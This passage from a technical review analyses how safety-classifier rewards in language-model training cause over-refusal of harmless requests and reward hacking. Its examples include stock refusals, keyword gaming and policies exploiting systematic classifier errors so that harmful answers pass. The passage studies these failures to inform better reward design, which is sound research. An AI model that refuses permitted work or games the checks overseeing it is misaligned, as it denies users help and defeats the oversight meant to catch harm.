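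Under Llama 2's rule, a flagged answer's reward is based on its safety score rather than a fixed penalty. For example, on an untagged prompt, a helpful answer with a helpfulness score of 0.70 earns 0.85 after the logit, while a refusal with an assumed score of 0.20 earns −1.39. If flagged answers have a safety score of 0.05, refusing earns more on average only when p, the chance that the helpful answer is flagged, exceeds 59%. If they have a safety score of 0.001, the threshold drops to 29%, because the logit keeps falling as the score approaches zero. False alarms with very low safety scores therefore encourage more refusal than false alarms just below the cutoff.

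### Chow's rule

Engineers working on pattern recognition solved the same problem decades earlier. A machine that reads handwritten digits, for example, can pass an unclear one to a person instead of guessing. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the optimal rule for when to decline. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the general rule that a system should decline when the expected loss from deciding is at least the penalty for declining.

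Relative to a helpful answer that passes, a flagged answer loses h + L and a refusal loses h − r₀. Under Chow's rule, the model should therefore refuse when p(h + L) is at least h − r₀. This is the inequality above, except that the model also refuses when the two sides are equal.

A policy can follow this rule without an accurate estimate of p, as long as the estimate falls on the correct side of the limit. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a two-class problem in which the penalty is 0.2 for declining and 1 for an error. The classifier should choose a class only if its probability exceeds 0.8, so it makes the same choice at 0.88 as at 0.96. But *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. A policy that has learned to treat every mention of a weapon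 as likely to be flagged would refuse so often that it earned less reward than it could.

Chow's machine declines to classify an object because it might misclassify it. With a safety cutoff, refusing can earn more reward even if the answer is plainly harmless, because the reward depends on the classifier's output. The refusal rule that maximizes reward is then not necessarily the best one for the user.

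### Where the chance of a flag comes from

Most classifiers used as rewards give the same text the same or nearly the same score every time, so the chance p comes mainly from the policy's sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the first few words often determine whether the response is a refusal. Most of the text to be scored hasn't been written at that point, so p is the share of possible continuations that the classifier would flag.

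Verdicts vary in this way in the Qwen team's data. The team sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt from Qwen3-4B and kept only the prompts that produced both safe and unsafe responses. This left 13,700 training samples for the model with visible reasoning and 6,700 for the model without it.

The optimal policy described earlier can adjust the probability of each answer separately. It would make flagged answers rare and keep helpful answers that pass, so p alone would do little to make it refuse. Over-refusal caused by flags therefore depends on the policy having limited control over its score.

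The earlier worked example, with its cutoff at 0.5 and risk scores normally distributed around an average that training can choose, shows how much this matters. Leaving out the KL penalty, the best the policy can do is:

| Standard deviation of risk scores | Best average risk | Chance of a flag | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 1.3% | 0.37 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 2.8% | 0.27 |

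Suppose a refusal earns 0.3. A policy with fine control earns more by answering, and its answers cluster just below the cutoff. With a standard deviation of 0.10, answering earns less than refusing, even at the best average. Flags would be rare in every row, but a policy with coarse control has to give up so much helpfulness to stay well below the cutoff that refusing earns more.

A single gate could therefore cause bunching on prompts where the policy controls its score well and refusals where it doesn't. This is an inference from a simplified model, and none of the experiments discussed here measured both how well a policy controls its score and how often it refuses.

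An experiment on logic problems supports one part of the argument, that a policy keeps taking a gamble more readily when it can improve its odds. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to decide whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. On the problems of interest, the wrong verdict always earned a reward of 0.6. The right verdict earned slightly more, but only if the model's supporting work passed a check, so the right verdict had a lower expected reward at the start of training.

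Bottman and Oblomkov paired each run that used the real check with a run that gave reward at random, at the model's initial success rate. In all nine pairs, the random run ended with the model almost always taking the guaranteed reward. Five of the nine runs with the real check ended with the model mostly giving the right verdict, because its work had improved enough to make the gamble worthwhile. By analogy, a safety classifier should cause more refusals when the policy can't learn to avoid its false alarms than when it can, even if the false alarm rate starts out the same.

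### Tagged prompts and flagged answers

The refusal rule applies when a harmless answer risks being flagged. A gate that sorts prompts can cause over-refusal even without that risk, if it misclassifies a harmless prompt as a safety prompt.

On a prompt with a safety tag, Llama 2's reward depends only on the safety score. If a refusal has a safety score of 0.99 and a useful, harmless answer has 0.95, the logits of those scores are 4.60 and 2.94. The refusal earns 1.65 more, although both responses are far above the cutoff. Neither making the answer more useful nor lowering a penalty for flagged answers reduces this gap.

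*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* also prioritises safety on prompts in its harmful category, and applies the KL penalty only to benign prompts. If a harmless prompt is wrongly categorised as harmful, the policy therefore loses much of the reward for usefulness, and no KL penalty keeps it close to its earlier behaviour on that prompt.

If over-refusal comes from wrongly tagged prompts, developers can improve the tags or give some credit for helpfulness on tagged prompts. If it comes from flagged answers, they can reduce false alarms or lower L or r₀. To find out which cause is at work, a developer could train a second policy with a smaller L. This should make refusals rarer on untagged prompts but have no direct effect on tagged ones. The test isn't perfect, because a tendency to refuse can spread from one kind of prompt to another.

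### Do trained models follow the rule?

The closest numerical test of the refusal rule uses mathematics instead of safety. Bottman and Oblomkov gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. In the rule's terms, h is 1, r₀ is 0, L is λ and p is the chance of being wrong. Initially, 70.1% of the model's answers were correct, so the rule predicts that it should stop answering once λ exceeds 2.34.

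| Penalty λ | Result after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| a quarter of 2.34 (two runs) | declined 1% and 3% of problems |
| 0.8 times 2.34 | declined 3% |
| 1.25 times 2.34 | still answered 94% |
| four times 2.34 (two runs) | declined 99% or more |

Rising accuracy explains the exception at 1.25 times the limit. At that penalty, answering earns more reward than declining if the model is right more than 75% of the time, and its accuracy on the training problems passed 75% within 40 steps. So the initial value of p doesn't determine the outcome if training can lower p. At the heaviest penalty, the model even declined every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training, although Chow's rule would have it keep answering them.

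Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied how training can make a model decline questions it can answer, in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, where its first token determined whether it answered or declined. The training set had enough hard questions that answering everything lost reward on average. On 500 separate questions that the model knew well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

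Removing the reward signal from only the hard questions kept the median at 1.000, so these questions had caused the collapse. According to Che and colleagues, the decision to answer depends on the same few features for many prompts, so making the model less likely to answer hard questions also makes it less likely to answer easy ones. Training a model to refuse harmful prompts could likewise make it refuse harmless ones, but this is an inference because their experiments contained no safety task. A single run with a seven-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but its median returned to 1.0 after several thousand more steps.

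The KL penalty does little to prevent over-refusal here. If the reference policy refuses with probability q and the wording of refusals doesn't change, always refusing incurs a penalty of at most β ln(1/q), which is 0.23 when q is 1% and β is 0.05. Che and colleagues also show that as answers become rare, the penalty's pull towards answering weakens in the same proportion as the reward's push.

The standard form of GRPO changes the limit because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. In a group of seven refusals and one answer, the answer's advantage is about +2.6 if it earns more than a refusal and −2.6 if it earns less, however large the penalty. Once refusals dominate, the update therefore favours answering whenever p is below 50%, even if L is 10 and the refusal rule gives a limit of 5.6%.

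While answers are still common, the size of the penalty matters and the update favours refusing. Che and colleagues derive that, on prompts between the two limits, the policy should settle at roughly one answer per group, so a model trained this way might refuse such prompts most of the time but not always. They confirmed the change in the limit by adding a small decision layer to a frozen model, not with full training.

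Other work applies the same comparison. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models with different penalties for wrong answers, and the resulting models differed in how cautious they were. Leading models barely changed their behavior when the prompt merely stated a penalty. *TIAR* (2026) notes that rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer set the confidence needed to answer at 50% for every question. It instead varies the reward for declining, from +1 when all of the model's attempts fail to −1 when all succeed, so the model is penalized for declining questions it can reliably answer.

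### Training on a safety verdict alone

The Qwen team's comparison comes closer to a real safety gate. The training prompts all came from the harmful categories of WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and the test prompts came from the same dataset. The table adds the model with visible reasoning to the earlier results, along with scores on Arena-Hard, a test of general answer quality, and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. All figures are percentages.

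| Visible reasoning | Reward | Refusals | Arena-Hard wins | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | none (original model) | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 |
| no | guard-only | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 |
| no | hybrid | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 |
| yes | none (original model) | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 |
| yes | guard-only | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 |
| yes | hybrid | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 |

The refusals under the guard-only reward agree with the rule, which gives a limit of zero. The model apparently also refused many of the harmless test prompts. It had never trained on a harmless prompt, so its refusals must have spread from harmful ones. Its mathematics score stayed about the same and its Arena-Hard score fell by no more than two points, with or without visible reasoning, so the refusals did not spread everywhere. The model seems to have learned to refuse whatever resembled the training prompts.

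The hybrid reward penalises refusals even though every training prompt is harmful, so a safe response that redirects the user can earn more than a plain refusal. This may partly explain the low refusal rates, although the added helpfulness score may also have contributed.

A guard-only reward doesn't always lead to blanket refusal. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) trained models of several sizes using only a safety classifier's feedback. The small model came to refuse almost everything, which the paper attributes to a lack of capacity. For the intermediate models, however, this reward worked best. This may be because refusing earns only p more than answering under a guard-only reward, so a model that soon learns to write answers that pass has little left to gain from refusing.

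### Safety questions about images

Yao and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how a reward that favours refusal affects harmless requests. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer or refuse questions about images. Another model labelled each item harmless, risky or ambiguous and wrote a reference response. They trained each policy first on examples, then with GRPO under one of three rewards.

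R1 depends mainly on the item's label and on whether the response contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot".

| Label | Refusal | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

R1 favours refusal, but it has no cutoff and no classifier that scores answers for harm. The reasoning behind the refusal rule still applies if p is the chance that an item is risky. Answering earns 3 more than refusing on a harmless item and 6 less on a risky one, so refusing has the higher expected reward when p exceeds one third. R1 also deducts 0.01 per word, so an answer 150 words longer than the refusal loses another 1.5, which lowers the threshold for p to one sixth.

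In the training set without ambiguous items, 234 of the 649 items (36%) were risky. Before the length penalty, a policy that always refused would average a reward of +0.12, while one that always answered would average −0.12. With ambiguous items included, always refusing would average +0.72 and always answering about zero.

R2 halves a modified version of these scores and adds up to 3 points for using words from the reference response. It also no longer scores refusals higher on ambiguous items. R3 adds points for mentioning things in the image and deducts points for unsupported words.

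Qwen3-VL-235B judged the post-training responses, using the image, the label and the reference. It counted a response as reward hacking if it refused unnecessarily, ignored the question, fell back on a short template or was otherwise too cautious to be useful. The hacking rate therefore differs from the refusal rate. The table gives the percentage of responses judged to be hacking on test sets without ambiguous items, except for the last column, which gives R2's results on ambiguous data.

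| Model size | R1 | R2 | R3 | R2, ambiguous data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 | 30.6 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 19.5 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

The 17-point fall from R1 to R2 at 2B is far larger than sampling error on the 320 test items. On harmless and risky items, R2's scores for refusing and answering imply a limit of 36%, close to R1's 33%, so the credit for matching the reference probably explains most of the improvement. A stock refusal shares few words with a helpful reference answer and so earns little of that credit.

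Under R1, ambiguous data raised the hacking rate to 48.1% at 2B and 39.3% at 4B. The increase at 2B was almost as large under R2 (5.1 points, against 5.5 under R1). R2 doesn't favor refusing ambiguous items, so R1's preference for refusing them may not be the main cause. Each increase is within about two standard errors of zero, although the rate rose in every comparison.

Larger models hacked less under R1, but many of their responses still got worse. At 32B, the judge scored 54.9% of responses under R1 below those the same model gave before reinforcement learning, compared with 26.4% under R2. These comparisons are better evidence of damage from training than the hacking rates, because Yao and colleagues report no hacking rate for the models before reinforcement learning. They report that hacking was more common among responses whose reward had risen, but the model may already have hacked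 on some of those items before training.

A model from the same family as the policies made all of these judgements, and people did not check them on a large scale. R3's results are harder to interpret. It produced 2–3 points more hacking than R2 at every size, which Yao and colleagues attribute to its keyword check, since a response can pass it by listing objects. On questions about charts, a similar reward that used a model as the checker reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%, but the task was different as well as the checker.

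In a separate stress test, refusing earned the most reward on every prompt. One exact refusal phrase earned +5, other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned +1, and everything else earned −1. Hacking rates were 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group without dividing by the standard deviation. The incentive to refuse was the same for both, so expected rewards alone aren't enough to predict how much a model will refuse after a given amount of training.

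## What happens when the classifier behind the gate is wrong?

The classifier behind a gate can pass a harmful answer (a missed harm) or flag a harmless one (a false alarm). A harmful answer that passes competes with safe answers on helpfulness, and picking the answer with the highest reward can turn a rare miss into a common result. A harmless answer that is flagged loses the reward it would have earned for being helpful. In experiments with best-of-N selection, missed harms became more common under one reward model and less common under another. The argument that training also amplifies them rests mostly on theory.

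### Separation, cutoffs and calibration

A gate uses a risk score only to check which side of the cutoff an answer falls on. How well this can work depends on separation, which is how reliably harmful answers score above harmless ones. The usual measure of separation is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing, and it doesn't depend on the cutoff.

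Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful answers are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but harmful answers have a higher mean score.

| Distance between the means | Cutoff | False alarms | Harm caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.93 | set for 5% false alarms | 5% | 90% | 0.98 |
| 2.93 | unchanged, but every score has risen by 0.6 | 15% | 97% | 0.98 |
| 1 | set for 5% false alarms | 5% | 26% | 0.76 |
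| 1 | set to catch 90% of harm | 61% | 90% | 0.76 |

When every score rises by 0.6, false alarms triple, even though the classifier ranks answers exactly as before. Raising the cutoff by 0.6 restores the original results. When the means are only 1 apart, no cutoff gives an acceptable result.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found real cases where a classifier's cutoff failed even though the classifier still ranked prompts about as well as before. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a language model's hidden states and set each cutoff to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the probe or cutoff. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst one it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC, which measures ranking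 quality, never changed by more than 0.0058. A gate whose classifier reads the policy's own hidden states could have the same problem during training, since every update changes those states.

A cutoff can also be wrong from the start if the developer chose it using unrepresentative data. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the cutoffs of several attack detectors to give a 5% false alarm rate on a curated set of instructions. One detector then flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on which language model it was attached to. Both studies tested classifiers that score prompts. A classifier that scores answers could fail in the same way, but neither study tested one.

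A classifier can lose its ability to separate safe from unsafe inputs when the data changes. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, trained probes to detect unsafe combinations of an image and a request. When they applied the probes to a different benchmark, AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67. Changing the cutoff wouldn't fix this, because the probes' scores ranked unsafe combinations above safe ones little more often than chance.

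Calibration is separate from AUROC. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 10% of the answers it gives a risk of 0.1 are harmful, for example. Rescaling the scores can change calibration, but it leaves AUROC unchanged if it preserves their order. The gate's decisions also stay the same if the cutoff is rescaled in the same way. Poor calibration therefore matters to a gate only if someone interprets the cutoff as a probability.

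It would be a mistake to read the scores of many published safety classifiers as probabilities. The standard measure of this problem is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured it for nine classifiers. Llama Guard 3 had an average ECE of 24.0% on answers. On adversarial prompts, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% despite an F1 score of 92.8% (F1 combines precision and recall). *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports lower ECEs for newer classifiers, with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, the classifier in the Qwen team's gate, and 8.8% for the paper's own model.

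Wachi and colleagues set their cutoff on Llama Guard 3's safety score at 0.95. If those scores were calibrated, at most 5% of the answers that passed would be harmful. But on their adversarial prompts, a second classifier judged 9.1% of the passing answers unsafe.

Some classifiers give almost no scores between zero and one, so a developer can't use them to make a gate slightly stricter. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a classifier that writes out its reasoning before its verdict and puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. With false alarms limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

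### Why the share of harmful answers matters

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful answers and flags 5% of harmless ones. The probability that a flagged answer is harmful still depends on how common harmful answers are. The table shows 1,000 answers for each rate of harmful answers.

| Harmful answers | Harmful and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Flags that are right | Passing answers that are harmful |
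|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% | 0.1% |

If harmful answers make up a share π of the total, the classifier catches a share t of them, and it flags a share f of the harmless ones, then the share of flags that are right is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) applies the same formula to detectors of AI-made images. If 1% of images are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of real images, about 48% of its flags are correct. *HALLMARK* (2026) gives an example from citation checking, where about 24 of every 25 citations that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms if 2% of citations are bad. It also notes that t and f don't depend on the base rate, so a ranking of tools by those two rates holds at any base rate.

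The policy changes the base rate of harmful answers during training. If they fall from half of all answers to one in a hundred, the share of penalties that land on harmless answers rises from 5% to 85%, with the same classifier. This doesn't in itself strengthen the incentive to refuse, because the refusal rule derived earlier depends on how often the classifier flags harmless answers to a given prompt, which is 5% in both cases. But late in such a run, most of what the policy learns from the penalties is where the classifier makes mistakes.

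Training also changes what the answers look like, so t and f may change too, which is harder to correct for. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compares the two kinds of change for systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When only the mix of cases had changed, reweighting the old data raised precision from 75.3% to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of cases. When the link between inputs and correct outcomes had changed, the old data could not correct for it, and the system needed fresh labels. A developer can recompute precision for a new base rate on paper, but has to label answers from the trained policy to learn the new rate of missed harm.

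### How selection amplifies missed harm

Wachi and colleagues define safety hacking as choosing an unsafe answer that passes the learned safety filter. In their account, the filter first lets some harmful answers through, which they call contamination. Choosing the passing answer with the highest reward then amplifies the missed harm if harmful answers are overrepresented among those with the top rewards.

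For one prompt, write Ψ_safe(t) for the probability that a sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above t. Write Ψ_harm(t) for the probability that it is harmful, passes and has a reward above t. The theorem says that the chance of selecting a harmful answer approaches 1 as the number of samples N grows if there are reward levels t_N for which

N · Ψ_safe(t_N) → 0 and N · Ψ_harm(t_N) → ∞.

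Each product is the expected number of such answers among N samples. So the condition is that, as N grows, there is always some level of reward that practically no safe answer reaches, but that more and more harmful answers that the classifier missed do reach.

For a fixed N, the chance of selecting a harmful answer is at least

(1 − Ψ_safe(t))^N − (1 − Ψ_safe(t) − Ψ_harm(t))^N,

which is the probability that no safe passing answer scores above t and at least one missed harm does. If 1% of samples are missed harms that outscore every safe answer, this comes to 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

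The condition depends on the highest rewards, not the average, so missed harms can have a lower average reward than safe answers and still meet it. Wachi and colleagues show that it holds when the reward model's errors are roughly normally distributed in both groups, their standard deviation is larger among the missed harms, and the answers' true quality varies only within a limited range. Spread had a similar effect in the earlier analysis of bunching, where a few very helpful risky answers were enough to draw the policy towards the cutoff.

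A small average error in the classifier gives no protection. Wachi and colleagues construct a case where the model gives one harmful answer with probability ε and one safe answer otherwise. The filter passes both, and the reward model scores the harmful one slightly higher. Selection then picks the harmful answer whenever it appears among the N samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.001, this is 63% with 1,000 samples and 95% with 3,000. In general, about 1/ε samples make it likely.

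With a cutoff of 0.95, the safety score's root-mean-square error in this case is only 0.03, and it shrinks towards zero as ε does. The average weights each mistake by how often the model gives that answer, and selection undoes that weighting. The reward model's error can also be arbitrarily small, because selection depends only on which of the two rewards is higher. This is a worst case, since the harmful answer outscores every safe alternative.

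Their simulation adds realistic overlap between safe answers and missed harms, which are harmful answers that pass the filter. Each sampled answer has a 0.39 probability of being safe and passing and a 0.01 probability of being harmful and passing; otherwise it fails. True quality is 0.8 for safe answers and 0.2 for missed harms. The measured reward adds random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for missed harms. As the number of sampled answers, N, increased from 1 to 8192, the rate of unsafe selection rose from 0.023 to 0.9996, and the average true quality of the chosen answer fell from 0.786 to 0.200.

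Among 8,192 samples, about 3,200 are safe answers that pass the gate, and the best of them typically scores around 1.5. Only about 82 are unsafe answers that the classifier missed, but the best of those scores around 2.6. When Wachi and colleagues gave the rewards in both groups a standard deviation of 0.2, the rate of unsafe selections fell to zero by N = 32. Choosing at random among the passing answers kept that rate near its starting value for every N. Drawing more samples was therefore harmful only when the rewards of the missed unsafe answers had a wide spread.

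### Exposure and competition

Wachi and colleagues split the unsafe selections in their language model experiment, described earlier, into two parts. Exposure covers cases where every passing candidate is harmful, so any choice would be unsafe. Competition covers the rest, where a safe candidate also passes but a harmful one has a higher reward. The table gives percentages of the cases in which at least one candidate passed. It includes a second filter, ShieldGemma, whose cutoff they set to pass about the same share of answers as the first. Some parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

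| Filter | Reward model | N | Exposure | Competition | Unsafe selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | either | 1 | 9.1 | 0 | 9.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Beaver | 256 | 1.6 | 11.7 | 13.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Skywork | 256 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 1 | 12.1 | 0 | 12.1 |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 256 | 1.0 | 13.8 | 14.8 |

With one candidate, there are no other answers to compete with, so all unsafe selections come from exposure. With 256 candidates, a safe passing answer is nearly always available, and exposure almost disappears. Under Llama Guard 3, exposure fell by 7.5 points regardless of the reward model. Competition added 11.7 points with Beaver, more than offsetting that drop, but only 5.3 points with Skywork.

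The two reward models ranked the same answers, with the same filter decisions and the same harm labels, so the difference in ranking alone explains the reversal. Knowing how much harm a filter misses therefore isn't enough for a developer to tell whether selection will increase or reduce harm, because that depends on the rewards of the harmful answers the filter misses. The reversal doesn't show that Skywork is safe at larger N, because the theorem concerns rewards so high that 256 samples may rarely reach them.

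Under Beaver, the rate rises by about four points with 256 times as many samples, which is modest compared with the simulation. Under ShieldGemma, it rises by less than three points, and the standard errors of the two rates are 1.0 and 1.3 points. The harm labels also came from a classifier. If that classifier tends to mistake detailed, harmless answers for harmful ones, some of the competition is between two safe answers. All the prompts were adversarial, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

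Limiting how strongly selection can concentrate on high-scoring answers puts a ceiling on the amplification, but it leaves the contamination in place.

### Harm accepted and harm missed

A system can make an unsafe choice even when its classifier is right. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases in an experiment with a simulated robot. At each decision, the robot's policy proposes N short sequences of actions. A simulator predicts the outcome of each sequence and scores it for safety and for progress on the task. The robot then chooses the sequence with the best equally weighted sum of the two scores. Khattar and colleagues deliberately added errors to this simulator, then checked each chosen action with an accurate one.

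Sometimes the simulator predicts a violation, such as touching a person's hand, but progress on the task outweighs the penalty in the weighted sum. Khattar and colleagues call this an accepted unsafe choice, and it can happen even when every prediction is right. In a missed unsafe choice, the simulator predicts no violation but the action causes one.

A gate removes every action with a predicted violation before comparing the rest. This prevents accepted harm, where an action is chosen despite a predicted violation, but not missed harm, where the violation isn't predicted. Khattar and colleagues tested such a rule on saved decisions in which the simulator misjudged the positions of objects by about 10 centimetres. The number of decisions with a missed unsafe choice rose from 95 with 5 candidate actions to 161 with 75.

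Part of that rise may come from a difference in which decisions were counted. With 5 candidates, the rule found no action that looked safe at 268 decisions, and Khattar and colleagues left those out. With 75 candidates, it always found one, so the count included every decision. If a quarter of those 268 decisions ended in a missed violation with 75 candidates, that would account for the whole increase.

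The results for two other kinds of error, both in how strongly the robot's arm responds to commands, don't have this problem, because they count choices made with the weighted sum. As N grew, missed unsafe choices rose from 17 to 50 under one error and from 16 to 42 under the other. A gate would have made these same choices, because an action with no predicted violation gets no safety penalty. If such an action has the highest weighted sum, it also makes the most progress of all the actions that look safe.

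Selection with a faulty simulator was still slightly better than no selection. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75. With an accurate simulator it fell to 4.5%, so the errors eliminated most of the improvement in safety. The paper also shows tasks where violations doubled, but Khattar and colleagues picked those after seeing the results.

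### From selection to training

The contaminated set of passing answers is the same in training as in selection, and so is the pull towards the highest rewards within it. The strength of that pull differs. Suppose a share ε of the reference policy's passing answers are missed harms, and each earns d more than a safe answer. By the formula for the optimal policy, missed harms make up half of the passing answers once

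d = β ln((1 − ε)/ε).

At β = 0.05, that takes an advantage of 0.23 if 1% of passing answers are missed harms and 0.35 if 0.1% are. Making missed harms ten times rarer thus raises the required advantage by only 0.12, whereas best-of-N selection would need about ten times as many samples. But best-of-N picks a harmful answer that wins by any margin. In training, the effect depends on the size of the margin, and an advantage of 0.01 at this β raises the odds of a missed harm by only 22%.

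The theorems of Wachi and colleagues don't cover training, because they assume independent samples from a fixed model. In training, an update that makes a missed harm more likely also puts more instances of it into the next batch. What the policy learns on one prompt can also spread to others, as refusals did in the experiments described earlier. Both effects could make training find missed harm faster than selection does. But a policy can only learn from answers it samples, usually a few per prompt at each step, and developers often stop training early. If a missed harm occurs once in a thousand answers, a run of 76,800 answers, the size used in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, would contain about 77 instances of it. In that study, the judge did pass some harmful answers with high confidence.

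Random errors are much less dangerous than systematic ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO with a pass-or-fail checker that sometimes makes random errors. In the paper's model, bad answers die out as long as good answers pass at a higher rate, and errors only slow this down. If bad answers pass at a higher rate, they take over. When the team trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python programming with artificial checker errors, accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

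The classifier in the base-rate example passes 95% of harmless answers and 10% of harmful ones, a difference of 0.85. If its errors are random, training against its verdicts should therefore eliminate harm. But if the 10% are all harmful answers in one style that always passes, harmless answers pass less often than that style (95% against 100%). By the same reasoning, the style should then spread, even though the classifier catches 90% of harmful answers overall. The policy could close the gap by learning which harmless answers get flagged and avoiding them. With a helpfulness branch, the outcome would then depend on which kind of answer the reward model scores higher.

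There is some evidence that real classifiers' errors are systematic. Lek and colleagues fed four safety classifiers variants of a request for credit card details, a little at a time. The phrase "credit card details" dominated the conventional classifiers' verdicts, and moving it within the sentence could reverse them. A policy can learn to exploit errors like these because, unlike random errors, they follow a pattern.

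Correcting the reward for a known error rate doesn't help with systematic errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) trained models on mathematics with a checker that randomly passed 10% of wrong answers and failed 20% of right ones. Adjusting for these rates brought the results close to those from a perfect checker. One of the paper's two adjustments subtracts a constant from the reward and divides the result by another constant, so all passing answers still earn the same amount, and a harmful answer that always passes would keep its full reward.

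### What false alarms cost

In best-of-N selection, a false alarm often matters little because another good candidate may pass. With ShieldGemma, the filter rejected the only candidate in 14.2% of cases at N = 1, but it rejected all 256 candidates for only 1.3% of prompts. (Since the prompts were adversarial, many of these rejections were probably correct.)

If the classifier always flags a harmless answer, training makes that answer less likely by the exponential factor derived earlier. For example, if the flagged answer gets a reward of −1 and a mediocre answer that passes gets 0.4, training at β = 0.5 makes the flagged answer about 16 times less likely relative to the mediocre one, however helpful the flagged answer is.

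A weighted sum is less sensitive to classifier errors. If the detailed answer in the example near the start was harmless, the gate wrongly rejected it, while the weighted sum with λ = 2 correctly selected it.

When particular words trigger false alarms, the policy can avoid the alarms by leaving those words out. This may produce a vaguer answer instead of a refusal, and a count of refusals wouldn't detect the loss. If no useful wording passes often enough, the refusal rule applies and refusing earns more reward than answering.

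A stricter cutoff causes more false alarms and may do little to reduce missed harm. Suppose answers pass if their safety score is at least 0.95, and the correct score is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. The classifier then flags a safe answer if it scores it more than 0.05 too low, but passes a harmful one only if it scores it at least 0.95 too high. Wachi and colleagues use the score's average error to derive upper bounds on the damage from both mistakes. Raising the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.95 quadruples their bound on the reward lost to false alarms and lowers their bound on the harmful share of passing answers by at most 29%.

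These are worst-case limits, and a real classifier could do much better. An overconfident classifier may come closer to them, because it can give many of the harmful responses it misses a safety score above 0.95, and those responses would still pass after the change.

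## Is a yes-or-no safety reward easier to exploit than a graded one?

The yes-or-no reward was easier to exploit in a direct comparison on an eight-billion-parameter model. Training on a safety judge's pass-or-fail verdict increased the amount of harm the judge confidently passed, while training on the same judge's probability reduced it. However, the pass-or-fail reward didn't cause more over-refusal, and human reviewers found far less harm than the automatic counts suggest. Hard pass-or-fail gates have also worked well in mathematics and in tasks where software can check whether an agent broke a rule. The reliability of the check explains much of the difference in results, but not all of it.

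### The same judge with and without a cutoff

*Jev-as-a-Reward* compares the two kinds of reward using Jev, a commercial safety judge that reads a prompt and an answer and returns the probability p that the answer is harmful. On harmful prompts, the probability reward is 1 − p. The cut reward is 1 if p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. An answer with p = 0.4 therefore earns 0.6 under the probability reward and 1 under the cut reward.

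The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps, using 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. They ran each reward with two random seeds. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the training pool, and the rest were borderline requests and general instructions. For these, the reward in both conditions was 1 minus the probability that the answer was a refusal.

So both conditions have a prompt gate and differ only on harmful prompts. On those prompts, neither condition scores passing answers for helpfulness, so the experiment tests a cutoff alone, not a complete gate like Llama 2's.

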